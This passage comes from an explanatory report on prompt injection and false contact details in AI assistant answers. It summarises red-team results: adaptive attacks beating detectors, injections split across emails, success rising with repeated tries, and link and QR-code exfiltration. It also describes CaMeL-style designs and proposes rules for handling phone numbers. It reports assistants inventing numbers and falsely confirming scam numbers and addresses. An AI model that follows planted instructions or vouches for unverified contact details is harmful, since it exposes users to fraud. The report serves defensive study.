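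Attackers can also adapt to a detector. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Nasr and others of 12 published defences, including detectors. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Attackers who knew which defence they faced and adjusted to it beat most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time.

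A well-written injection may contain nothing that looks like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of a businesslike email about staff restructuring, which worked in 50 percent of tests on ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI reports that classifiers don't usually catch such messages, because detecting them means recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) adds that an attacker can divide an injection among several emails or pages, each of which looks harmless to a filter that checks them one at a time.

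None of these filters is likely to stop source poisoning, which doesn't need a hidden instruction.

### Training the model to ignore instructions

A developer can also try to make the model treat everything in an email as information and never as a command. Google surrounds the email with reminders to do only what the user asked. Microsoft (2025) uses a technique called Spotlighting to set untrusted text apart from the user's request. Such measures require few resources and can improve the assistant's performance. When Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the user's request after each step, GPT-4o completed 86 percent of its ordinary tasks, up from 69 percent. But Nasr's attackers beat both Spotlighting and repeated requests more than 95 percent of the time.

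Training on examples of attacks seems to have helped more. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps looking for injections that work. The newest published rates come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Some of the tests used attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan.

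| Test | Earlier result | Newer result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, success per query | 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks on OpenAI's models, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's attacks on Anthropic's models, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| 129 scenarios with a browser agent | Not given | Claude Opus 5: 0% |

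The two companies may have used different sets of Gray Swan's attacks, so the table doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is safer than GPT-6 Astra. A result of zero in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent. Google tests Gemini with and without each new defence, according to Gavish, but it hasn't published the rates.

Some of the improvement in products comes from software around the model. In an older Anthropic test with a browser agent, attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent of the time with Anthropic's improved safeguards.

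Attacks are more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the success rate rose from 4.7 percent after one attempt to 33.6 percent after ten and 63.0 percent after a hundred. A scammer who targets a single company's finance department can keep trying, whereas one who sends a single email to each of many people has to rely on the single-attempt rate.

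At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21 percent, the invented warning scam with 50,000 emails would produce 105 false warnings, about three calls and probably no more than one payment. The criminal would lose money at $300 a victim and roughly break even at $3,000. These estimates assume that the rate applies to false warnings, which nobody has established. The goals in Gray Swan's tests are harmful actions, such as stealing data, deleting it or moving money. A model that refuses to transfer $5,000 to a stranger might still add a one-sentence false warning to a summary.

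Training can also make a model too cautious. Genuine emails often contain instructions, such as a clinic asking a patient to confirm an appointment by phone. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a good defence must not suppress instruction-like text that the task requires as information. A model that ignored the clinic's request completely would leave the phone number the patient needed out of its summary.

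### Links and images in the answer

Once the model has written an answer, the app can change what the user sees. Gemini checks links against Google Safe Browsing, Google's blocklist, and replaces dangerous ones with "suspicious link removed". This rarely inconveniences anyone, but blocklists miss most new scam sites. Gavish writes that Google can also block a particular kind of link with a simple settings change, which is faster than retraining a model. This helps only after Google has learned of the attack.

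OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different check, which uses an index of web addresses that OpenAI's software has found on the public web without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can open an address automatically if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, it tries another website or shows the user a warning.

This check is meant to prevent data theft. It should catch a link like the one in Permiso's Copilot test, which contained text from the user's Teams messages, because nobody would have published that exact address. An ordinary phishing page can still pass if OpenAI's software has already found it. Pages planted for assistants to find are especially likely to pass, since they have to be public to work. OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate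 the user.

OpenAI considered allowing only links to well-known websites but found that some reputable websites automatically forward visitors to other addresses, and that frequent warnings lead people to click through without thinking. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, the app asks users to approve certain links, including every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it. The page warns that a third party may lie to ChatGPT and tells users to make sure they trust the website. A user who asked ChatGPT to find the right website may not know how to judge whether to trust it.

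Blocking remote images is simpler. Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, so an attacker can't show a QR code stored on their own server or learn when someone reads the answer. However, users also lose genuine photographs and charts, and the control doesn't affect links or phone numbers. Embrace The Red, a blog about AI security, describes how Gemini in Google Colab, a tool for writing and running code, could still display an attacker's links after Google fixed the image problem. Google then routed those links through a page that asks for confirmation.

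Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says its author reported the image problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft blocked most images in Bing Chat that May, while OpenAI showed little interest in fixing ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's January 2026 article, its address check applies to images, but a few months later Permiso got ChatGPT to load a QR code from Permiso's own server. Permiso doesn't explain why the check failed to stop it. Even a working check would allow a QR code whose address was already in the index.

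### Phone numbers and source labels

The link and image controls don't apply to a phone number in plain text. Figueroa suggests scanning Gemini's answers for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, then flagging or removing them. This would have caught the false Gmail warning, but Figueroa gives no test results. A filter that removed every phone number would also remove legitimate ones from summaries of emails from dentists, schools and delivery companies. A filter that looked only for urgent wording would miss a calmly worded sentence giving a fake number for airline refunds.

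Under a narrower rule, the app could remove any phone number that appears in the summary but not in the visible text of the email. Genuine emails would seldom trigger this rule, and the software wouldn't have to judge whether the wording sounded urgent. The rule would fail if the attacker put the number in a visible signature and hid only the instruction to repeat it.

Provenance labels leave the text in place and show where it came from. Figueroa recommends separating the assistant's own words from quoted material and letting users ask why a line is there. A label such as "from an email by an unknown sender" beside a password warning would restore a clue that the summary had removed. The label should be readable without a click, because few people open the links under AI answers.

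The app has to attach the source label, because a model can get its own sources wrong, as Bing Chat did in the 2023 experiments. Labels take up space, and people may stop noticing them if they appear beside every sentence. A label could even make a planted number more convincing, since "from a university website" might sound reassuring.

### Why tracking data doesn't stop a false sentence

In its March 2026 article, OpenAI says an attack needs a source and a sink. The source is something the attacker can influence, such as a web page. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. Some security designs track data from source to sink, so that a fixed rule can stop a dangerous action even if the attacker has manipulated the model.

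One such design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works in four steps:

1. One model sees the user's request, but none of the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A second model, which can't take actions, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the plan needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and tags each piece of information with where it came from and who may receive it.
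4. Before any action, the software checks the tags against fixed rules.

In CaMeL, a hidden command to forward the user's mailbox can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the command. Narisetty and colleagues, who compare CaMeL with six similar designs, report that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded, but it needed about 2.8 times as much text processing.

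Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email. The plan is to read the email, summarise it and display the result. Hidden text in the email makes the second model add a false password warning with a phone number to the summary. The plan hasn't changed and the software has taken no forbidden action, so the warning passes every check and appears on the screen.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such text-to-text attacks from its goals. The same limit applies to the other designs that control actions, and Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more text written by AI agents. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly noted in 2024 that isolating the model that reads untrusted text would not stop an attack in which a hotel listing contains instructions to recommend that hotel.

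The gap remains in newer work. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (November 2026) describes a design meant to stay secure even when an attacker completely controls the model. It aims to ensure that every executed action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, matches what the user authorised. The design could meet that goal while the model still put a scammer's phone number in every answer.

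These designs can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes and increase the computation it uses. When Narisetty and colleagues tested one called Progent on a small model, successful attacks fell from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, but completed tasks fell from 45 to 27 percent and the agent made about 15 times as many calls to the model. Someone who only wanted summaries would face much of this burden and get no protection from a false warning.

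### Marking contact details with their source

Developers could extend data tracking by treating the display of a contact detail as a sink. The software could then apply a rule to each phone number or link separately. A rule against showing any untrusted text wouldn't work, because an email summary consists almost entirely of untrusted text.

Suppose the app keeps a copy of everything the model reads, with the source of each passage. When the model has drafted an answer, the app finds every contact detail in it and searches the saved text for the same digits or address. In this invented example, a user asks for a summary of new email and for some phone numbers:

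| Number in the draft answer | Where the app finds it | What the app does |
|---|---|---|
| An airline's main line | The airline's own website | Displays it with the website's name |
| A number to call about a stolen password | Hidden text in a stranger's email | Removes it |
| The airline's "refund desk" | A PDF on a university website | Withholds it, or displays it with a label naming the PDF |
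| A small hotel's reception | Nowhere | Removes it, because the model may have invented it |

Tracing a phone number or link back to untrusted text should be easier than tracing ordinary sentences. Narisetty and colleagues point out that software outside a model can't observe how the model transformed untrusted text. A false warning might not share a single phrase with the email that caused it, but its phone number has to match the one in the email exactly. Searching for the number would also take little computation, since it needs no extra calls to a model.

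A failed search would usually be harmless. If the model removed emojis from between the digits of a planted number, the app would find no match and delete the number. A number spelled out in words could still get through, because the app might not recognise it as a phone number. Advice to search for a company name that the scammer had invented could also get through.

The third row of the table is the hardest. CaMeL treats both the airline's website and the university's PDF as untrusted, since neither the user nor the assistant's operator wrote them. To tell them apart, the app needs to know which website belongs to the airline. It might manage that for large companies, but many small businesses publish their numbers only on social media or in directories. Withholding all those numbers would make the assistant much less useful.

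The tags can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that most designs trust whatever the user types, including text pasted from elsewhere. If someone pasted a scam message and asked whether its number was real, the number would look trusted. To avoid this, the app would have to treat the number as user-supplied, which isn't evidence that it belongs to the company.

Narisetty and colleagues compared no design that does this, so its error rate is unknown. In theory, it should stop numbers copied from hidden text and most invented ones. It would stop planted numbers only where the app had a reliable record of the official channel.

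### What the benchmarks count

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL and Progent, gives an agent 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat (Slack) accounts. It combines these tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 security tests. Debenedetti and colleagues define an attack as successful if the agent carries out the malicious actions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) likewise describes the benchmark as measuring success by the agent's actions and the resulting state of the accounts.

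One attack goal in the Slack tests is to get the agent to send a phishing link to a colleague called Alice. This goal requires an action, so showing the same link to the user would not meet it.

There is at least one exception. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a travel test in which hidden text in hotel reviews tries to make the assistant recommend a particular hotel. The agent's actions look normal, and the attack succeeds only in the wording of the final answer. AgentDojo combines each attack goal in its travel tests with 20 tasks, so this goal accounts for 20 of the 629 tests, and a system that failed only those 20 would have an attack success rate of about 3 percent.

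A low attack success rate on reading tasks may not show that an assistant would resist a planted phone number. In Narisetty and colleagues' experiment, the small model resisted every attack on its email and calendar tasks, even without a defence. In one test, it read a calendar entry that told it to forward a security code and delete an email, ignored the instruction and correctly listed the user's appointments. That attack required several actions unrelated to the question. The experiment didn't include an instruction to add a phone number to the list, which would have fitted the task much better.

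AgentDojo could test whether an assistant repeats a planted phone number without being redesigned. Researchers can add new attacker goals, and its success checks can already read the assistant's final answer, so a new goal could count an attack as successful if the planted number appeared there. The test would also need emails with genuine numbers that the answer should keep. Otherwise, an assistant that deleted every number would get a perfect score.

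## How an assistant should answer when contact details are involved

Filters and source labels can remove or mark a suspicious phone number, but the assistant still has to answer the user. Most assistants almost always give a number when asked. In a test by Seer Interactive, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode did so 99 percent of the time and ChatGPT 97 percent. The agency reported a headline error rate of 36 percent, so the models often gave a wrong number when they could have said they had no reliable one.

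When the models gave no number, the usual answer was that they had no current contact information, that the company had no phone support, or that the user should go to the company's website. Customers can act on a referral to the website, but if the answer is only that the model doesn't know, they are left to search elsewhere and may find a planted number.

### Five ways to answer

An assistant can simply repeat any contact detail it finds. This works well for most email. A patient who asks for a summary of a message from their dentist probably wants the phone number in it, and a warning would only get in the way. But the assistant will also repeat a scammer's number, which will look as trustworthy as the rest of the summary.

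Naming the source of a phone number or link adds only a few words, and an unlikely source may make the user suspicious. But Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, warns in AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* that source links can make matters worse by giving "a false sense of validity". Naming the source is more useful if the assistant also says whether the company itself runs it.

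The assistant can instead look up the organisation's official channel and give the contact details published there. The user gets a working number, and the assistant doesn't have to judge whether the original was malicious. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes a Google feature that provides official customer support details. The lookup takes time, though, and depends on finding the right website. Replacing a number without telling the user can also mislead them. Someone who asks what is in an email needs to know if its number differs from the company's own, because that may be a sign of fraud.

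Another option is to give no number and direct the user to a channel they already have, such as the number on the back of a bank card. The assistant can't get that number wrong, but the user has to find it, and the official channel may fail. Marcia Hannon searched for a number only after her airline's own channels had failed, so advice to contact the airline would have sent her back to those channels.

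Withholding contact details without offering an alternative is the easiest way for a developer to avoid showing false ones, but it can still do harm. A person whose card has just been stolen may lose more money while they look for the bank's number, and a stranded traveller may turn to a search engine and find a scammer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, states that an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe. OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), gives the example of a user asking for the phone number and email address of Toronto's mayor. The approved answer gives the office's contact details, and a refusal on privacy grounds counts as a violation.

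The case against withholding a number is strongest in an emergency. A person in the United States who asks how to call an ambulance should get 911 at once, without a list of sources. Local non-emergency lines are more difficult because few people know them by heart. AARP reports that people who searched Google for the police non-emergency line in Salem, Oregon, got the number of Melanie Mitchell's husband, who received voicemails about things like an erratic driver on the highway. Mitchell, an AI researcher, concluded that Google's AI had made up the number because it appeared nowhere else online. A good answer would have taken the number from the city's website and added that anyone in immediate danger should call 911.

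### Four questions to ask about a contact detail

An assistant could choose among these answers by working through four questions:

1. Who supplied the detail?
2. Does the named organisation control that source?
3. Did the user ask for the detail?
4. What could a wrong detail cost?

A contact detail may come from the user, the company that runs the assistant, a page or email, or the model itself. An airline that runs its own chatbot can put its support number in the chatbot's standing instructions, and the chatbot can rely on that number. If a user pastes a text message, the number in it comes from whoever wrote the message. If the assistant can't find any source for a number, it should assume the model invented it.

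An organisation controls a source if it decides what appears there. An airline controls its contact page, but not a directory or a customer's post in the airline's discussion forum, even though the forum is on the airline's domain. The name shown on an email doesn't prove who sent it, because the sender chooses that name.

Whether the user asked for a phone number matters because leaving one out does more harm when the user wanted it. If the user asked only for a summary, a number with a demand to call is there because someone else wanted them to see it. The number may still be genuine, since clinics and delivery companies also ask people to call, but the assistant has less reason to pass it on unchecked.

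The fourth question determines how much doubt is acceptable. Let *f* be the chance that the number is false, *L* the average loss when someone calls a false number, and *S* what the user saves by getting a genuine number immediately. If the user will call whatever number they get, showing it is worthwhile only when

(1 − *f*) × *S* > *f* × *L*, which means *f* < *S* ÷ (*S* + *L*).

The amounts below are invented. The airline loss is based on one caller in five paying $300, as in the earlier refund example, and the bank loss on one in five losing $10,000.

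| Number requested | Saved by having it (*S*) | Average loss if false (*L*) | Highest acceptable chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline refund line, easy to find elsewhere | $5 | $60 | 7.7% |
| Airline refund line, hard to find elsewhere | $20 | $60 | 25% |
| Bank fraud line, easy to find elsewhere | $5 | $2,000 | 0.25% |

For the bank, the assistant would have to be at least 99.75 percent sure, an invented limit that allows a 0.25 percent risk. In Netcraft's test of login questions, 0.28 percent of the links were malicious, slightly above that limit. No assistant can estimate the risk of a single phone number that precisely, so the sensible rule for banks is to show only numbers from the bank's own channels.

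The 25 percent limit for the airline shows why a doubtful number can be better than none, but only if those are the only options. If the assistant can find the official number in a few seconds, it has no reason to risk giving a doubtful one.

Together, the four questions lead to these answers:

| What the assistant has found | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A detail from a source the organisation controls | Give it and name the source |
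| A detail from another source, when an official one is available | Give the official detail, and mention the difference if the user asked about the original |
| A detail from another source, with no official one available and little to lose | Give it with its source and state that it is unconfirmed |
| A detail from another source, with no official one available and a lot to lose | Withhold it and direct the user to a channel they already have |
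| A detail with no source | Withhold it and look for an official one |

If the user didn't ask for a phone number, the assistant doesn't need to search for a replacement. It can describe the message and point to the official channel. The procedure also avoids putting a warning on every number, since people would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

### Why copies and test calls don't confirm a number

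Several pages that list the same phone number count as one source if they copied one another, and an assistant usually can't tell whether they did. Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence that the number is genuine.

In the earlier example, five independent pages raised the odds that an airline's number was real by a factor of 1,024. Suppose each page has an 80 percent chance of listing the number if it is genuine and a 20 percent chance if it is false, but a false number also has a 1 percent chance of having been planted on all five pages by a scammer. The factor then falls to about 32. Finding more copies can't remove that 1 percent chance, because a scammer who can plant a number on five pages can probably plant it on fifty.

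An assistant should judge a phone number by how many separate organisations a scammer would have to deceive or hack to plant it, not by how many pages list it. One person can put PDFs containing the same false number in ten open upload folders, but getting that number onto both a bank's website and the back of its cards would require interfering with two systems that the bank controls. Agreement between two AI assistants adds little evidence, because both may have searched the same pages.

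Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* advises people to copy a number into a second search before calling. A complaint about the number is a good reason not to call, but finding no complaints means little, since the number may be new. The search may also bring up more of the scammer's own pages.

Calling a number is a poor way to check whether it's genuine, because a scammer will answer with the bank's name and confirm that the caller has reached the right place, just as a bank employee would. The scammer may also sound well informed, as the one who took Alex Rivlin's call did. Calling also reveals that the person has a problem with an account, and some numbers charge a high rate for the call.

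Calling a number can occasionally prove that it is false. F-Secure's researchers called a supposed airline number and reached someone who claimed to work for Microsoft. But they were prepared for a scam and had no booking at risk. Ordinary users should instead call a number they already trust and ask whether the other one belongs to the company. They should also check a suspicious email through a trusted contact, because a reply goes to whoever sent it.

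### A summary of an email about a locked account

Suppose someone asks for a summary of an email that has the name Northfield Bank, an invented company, in the sender field. The email states that the recipient's account is locked and gives a number to call. A poor summary would be:

> Northfield Bank has locked your account because of suspicious activity. Call 800-555-0174 within two hours to restore access.

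This turns the sender's claims into facts and repeats the deadline as though the assistant agreed with it. The bank doesn't control the source as far as the assistant can tell, the user didn't ask for a number, and a mistake could empty the account. A better summary would be:

> This email claims to be from Northfield Bank. It says your account is locked and asks you to call a number within two hours. I can't confirm that the bank sent it, so I've left the number out. You can check your account in the bank's app or by calling the number on the back of your card.

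The better answer doesn't call the email a scam, so it is still accurate if the bank sent it. The user still learns what the email asks them to do and gets a safe way to respond. Anyone who needs the number, for instance to report it, can open the email or ask for the exact wording.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to the assistant, the summary should mention it, because it gives the user good reason to distrust the sender. In a similar example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user pastes an article that includes a request to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward the results to a stranger. In the approved answer, the assistant does the task the user asked for, points out the strange request and asks whether the user wants it carried out.

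If an email about moving a dental appointment includes a phone number, the assistant can repeat it and say that it came from the email. It can't confirm who sent the email, but the patient would probably lose little by calling a wrong number. It could write, "The email asks you to call 555-0136 to choose a new time." If the same email asked for card details to cover an overdue bill, the assistant should instead point the patient to a number from an earlier visit.

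### A request for an airline's support line

Now suppose a traveller asks for the refund line of Larkspur Air, also invented. A poor answer would be:

> The most commonly used number for Larkspur Air refunds is 800-555-0142. Agents are available 24 hours a day. Have your booking reference and card details ready.

"Commonly used" may mean only that the number appears on many pages, and the advice about card details prepares the traveller to hand them over. A better answer would be:

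> Larkspur Air's contact page (larkspurair.example/contact) lists 800-555-0118 for refunds. The line is open from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. If you can't get through, you can request a callback using the form on the same page.

The traveller asked for a number, so the assistant gives one and names the page it came from. The callback form gives them another official way to get in touch, which may stop them from searching for a different number while they wait. The assistant should leave out any other numbers it found, because a tired traveller might copy the wrong one, even from a warning.

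The assistant has to open the contact page before citing it, because a model can call a website official without any evidence, as Perplexity did with a shop selling Stüssy clothes. If the page lists no phone number, the assistant could answer:

> I couldn't find a refund number on Larkspur Air's website. The airline handles refunds through the "My bookings" page and online chat. Other websites list phone numbers, but I couldn't trace any of them to the airline.

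### A question about whether a number is genuine

The last example begins with a text message. Someone has received a security alert in Northfield Bank's name and asks the assistant whether the number in it is genuine. A poor answer would be:

> Yes, 800-555-0163 is a genuine Northfield Bank number. The bank uses it for security alerts, so you should call as soon as possible.

Meta's chatbot made this mistake with a fake Facebook help line in 2024. In *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, O'Shea (2025), a writer for the New Zealand consumer organisation Consumer NZ, describes a similar case involving an email address. O'Shea's partner received an email claiming that malware called FluBot had infected their Android device. O'Shea searched for the sender's address, hoping to find warnings from other people. Instead, an AI Overview described it as a legitimate address that Google used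 for Android security alerts and recommended taking appropriate action. For O'Shea's partner, that would have meant installing the software in the scammer's email.

O'Shea asked Google's press office, an option most people don't have, and it quickly confirmed that the address had nothing to do with the company. Sean Lyons of Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation, advised readers to contact the supposed sender by a different route from the one the message used, and to look for more than one reliable source. O'Shea had tried to check independently, but the AI Overview gave a false confirmation under Google's name.

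A better answer about the bank's number would be:

> I can't confirm that number. Northfield Bank's contact page lists 800-555-0120 and doesn't mention 800-555-0163. The bank may have numbers it doesn't publish, but you don't need to use this one. You can call 800-555-0120 or the number on your card to ask whether the bank sent you an alert.

This answer is safe whether the alert is real or fake. If the assistant said the number was fake and was wrong, the customer might ignore a real warning about a theft from their account. Calling the official number lets them deal with a real problem without trusting the message.

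If the number in the message matches the one on the bank's website, the assistant can confirm the match and tell the user to dial it. If the user is asking about the number shown for a call they received, the assistant should add that scammers can fake caller ID, so a genuine number on the screen doesn't prove that the bank is calling. The user should hang up and dial the number themselves.

### What the developers' published rules cover

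OpenAI's *Model Spec* resolves conflicts between instructions with a ranking called the Chain of Command. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer who built the app and then those from the user. By default, attachments, quoted text and web pages have no authority, so a model must treat any instructions in them as information.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles the attacks on email summaries. A web page includes an instruction for language models to add a "Read more" link to their answers, and the approved answer leaves the link out. The same rule should stop a model from following hidden instructions to add a false password warning.

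The rule that a model should treat web pages as information rather than instructions doesn't cover false statements. A model could follow it perfectly and still repeat a planted page's false refund number for Larkspur Air.

Two other examples in the *Model Spec* concern the choice of source. In one, a user asks about a tax credit, and the assistant finds a page that offers instant verification through a link containing the user's Social Security number and income. In the approved answer, the assistant ignores the link and refers the user to official resources from the IRS, the American tax authority. This matches the procedure above, although OpenAI uses the example mainly to show how a model can leak personal data by opening a link.

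In the other example, someone asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas. The approved answer gives contact details for the agents who "seem to have the most online presence". Online presence is a reasonable way to find a busy estate agent, but scammers can create one by publishing many pages. The example doesn't tell the model to check that each number comes from the agent's own website.

OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* since that version. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes could help when a user asks about a phone line that doesn't exist or wants the assistant to confirm a number it can't check.

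Askell and colleagues set a similar rule for Claude. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding what to do for the user. They also tell Claude to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites, which covers false statements as well as instructions. This second rule may not help with PDFs planted on university and government websites, which seem reliable.

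Anthropic generally prefers to train Claude to use judgement rather than follow strict rules. But Askell and colleagues accept that rules make sense when mistakes are very costly, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Bank phone numbers arguably meet all three conditions. A firm rule to take them only from the bank's own channels would therefore fit Anthropic's approach, though Askell and colleagues don't propose one.

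Google's public advice mostly asks users to be careful. Its help page on prompt injection tells people to avoid links from untrustworthy sources and to be cautious with files from unknown senders, but doesn't mention phone numbers. The AI Overview that misled O'Shea had a small-print note at the bottom that AI responses may include mistakes. When O'Shea asked about the error, Google replied that most AI Overviews are helpful and factual and that people can easily visit the links to learn more. This leaves users to check the answers themselves, but few of them open the links.

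Technology journalists give more specific advice. Android Authority recommends using only numbers from official company websites. Tom's Guide tells readers to ignore every contact detail in an AI Overview when they need customer service, financial services or technical support. That rule is easy to remember, and it protects people even if the assistant follows no rules. But Tom's Guide is wrong that visiting the official website guarantees verified information, because people can land on a copy of the site, and criminals can hack the real one.

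Set against the four questions, the developers' guidance has different gaps:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the detail? | Ranks the sources of instructions | Separates users' requests from instructions in documents and search results | Tells users to be careful with content from strangers |
| Does the organisation control the source? | Prefers official resources in some examples | Asks for scepticism towards unreliable websites | Offers a separate feature for official customer support |
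| Did the user ask for it? | Tells models to ignore instructions unrelated to the task | Tells Claude to consider what the user wants | Doesn't address this in its help page |
| What could a wrong detail cost? | Asks for extra care before actions with serious side effects | Weighs the cost of errors in general terms | Doesn't address this in its help page |

These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge something similar about Claude. Developers could test a rule about contact details more easily than most rules, because they can check whether a number in an answer matches the one on the official page.

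### Small firms, hacked websites and missing phone lines

Many small businesses have no website. For a village guesthouse, the closest thing to an official channel may be a social media page or map listing that the owner manages. The assistant can give the phone number found there, name the source and say that it couldn't confirm who runs the page or listing. If the user has stayed there before, an old receipt or booking email is a better source.

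With small firms, the wrong number may belong to another honest business. Android Authority mentions a Reddit user who complained that an AI Overview was sending one company's customers to a client of his. The assistant can reduce such mistakes by matching the address and town as well as the name. The acceptable risk also depends on the purpose of the call. A directory number is good enough for asking a guesthouse about breakfast, but a guest who plans to pay a large deposit by phone should check the number against something the guesthouse has sent or printed.

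A hacked official website is harder to deal with because checking who runs the site doesn't expose the false number. In another example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user asks the assistant to follow security instructions on their company's internal wiki, which an attacker has altered. In the approved answer, the assistant notices that the page tells staff to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access, and it asks the user to confirm before doing anything. A changed phone number offers no such clue because it looks as plausible as the real one.

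The assistant could compare the number on the company's website with the one in its app or on an earlier copy of the contact page. A recent change that appears in only one place would justify withholding the number, at least for a bank. Companies change their numbers, so the assistant would sometimes withhold a genuine one. Whenever it withholds a number, it should direct the customer to their card or the app. If a criminal has changed every channel the assistant can see, no rule for writing answers will let it detect the change.

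Some organisations have no public phone line. Their customers still search for one, and scammers may be the only people publishing a number. The assistant should not give the user the best match it can find. If the organisation states on its own website that it offers no phone support, the assistant can tell the user this and add that any support number published in the organisation's name is probably a scam.

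If the website doesn't mention phone support, the assistant should say only that it couldn't find a number there. Saying that the company has no phone line is a much stronger claim, and if it is wrong, a customer may give up on a line that exists. Whether the company has no phone line or the assistant just couldn't find a number, the answer should include any other help the company offers, such as a help form or an account recovery page, so that the user has an alternative to searching again.

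## Who removes false contact details and who bears the loss

Even a careful assistant will sometimes give out a scammer's number, for instance after a criminal has altered a company's own website. Several other parties can then stop the scam or limit the loss, but none of them controls every step of the process.

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Block a number or link in all its answers | Take the false page off the web |
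| Impersonated brand | Report the number and publish the right one | Delete anything from other people's websites |
| Website hosting the page | Delete the page and fix the flaw that let it in | Remove copies elsewhere |
| Phone company or domain registrar | Disconnect the number or suspend the web address | Stop the scammer from getting another one elsewhere |
| Bank or card company | Stop or reverse the payment | Recover passwords the victim has given away |

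Most organizations that can act against a false phone number can do so only after someone reports it. A bank can act sooner because its software may flag an unusual payment even when the bank doesn't know how the scam began.

### How AI companies handled the reports

*Dark Sourcery* found scam numbers in AI answers, and its researchers reported them. According to Globes, Google replied that misleading AI output was "out of scope" for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted said the problem was not theirs to fix because nobody had breached their systems. Globes quotes no spokesperson for any of these companies, so this is the researchers' account.

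Permiso also had trouble getting OpenAI to accept its report on false alerts in ChatGPT's page summaries. Its timeline for 2026 is:

- **29 April:** Permiso submits a report through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties.
- **30 April:** OpenAI replies that it can't reproduce the problem from the details supplied.
- **1 May:** Permiso sends a new report with fuller instructions and screenshots. The reviewers first mark it "Not Applicable" and later call it a duplicate of an earlier report.
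- **7 May:** Permiso seeks further discussion of the wider impact, including phishing and QR codes.
- **29 May:** Permiso publishes its findings.

OpenAI's first reply was quick, and its request for better instructions was reasonable. The "duplicate" label suggests that OpenAI already knew about the problem. Permiso published 30 days after its first report, whereas many security researchers give a company 90 days.

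The companies have a case, because bug bounties exist for software flaws and an assistant that repeats a false web page may have no faulty code to repair. Paying for reports of wrong answers could also encourage fraud, since anyone could plant a false number, wait for an assistant to repeat it and claim a reward. And if engineers can't reproduce an error, they can't easily tell whether a change has fixed it.

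These are good reasons not to pay a bounty, but they don't justify leaving the number in place. The planted page and the phone line don't vary the way the assistant's answer may, so a reviewer could open the page, compare its number with those on the airline's contact page, and ask the airline whether it owns the number.

Google already removes false phone numbers from business listings. In 2023, a Delta passenger named Shmuli Evers called a false number he found on Google, then discovered fraudulent numbers in the listings of many major airlines. Scammers had used a feature that lets the public suggest corrections. Google told Chieffi (2025) that it had begun reversing the changes, suspending the accounts involved and adding protections, but gave no typical removal time. Google can correct a listing by editing the stored record. To keep a false number out of AI answers, which are generated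 anew each time, it would have to block the number or the page it came from.

People whose private numbers appear in AI answers can ask Google to remove them, and SOFX's *AI chatbots doxxed users by giving out real phone numbers* reports that Google reviews these requests. The article also quotes a Reddit user who called the support forms "a complete dead end" and was still getting unwanted calls every day, though one complaint can't show how well the process usually works.

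### What brands and phone companies have done

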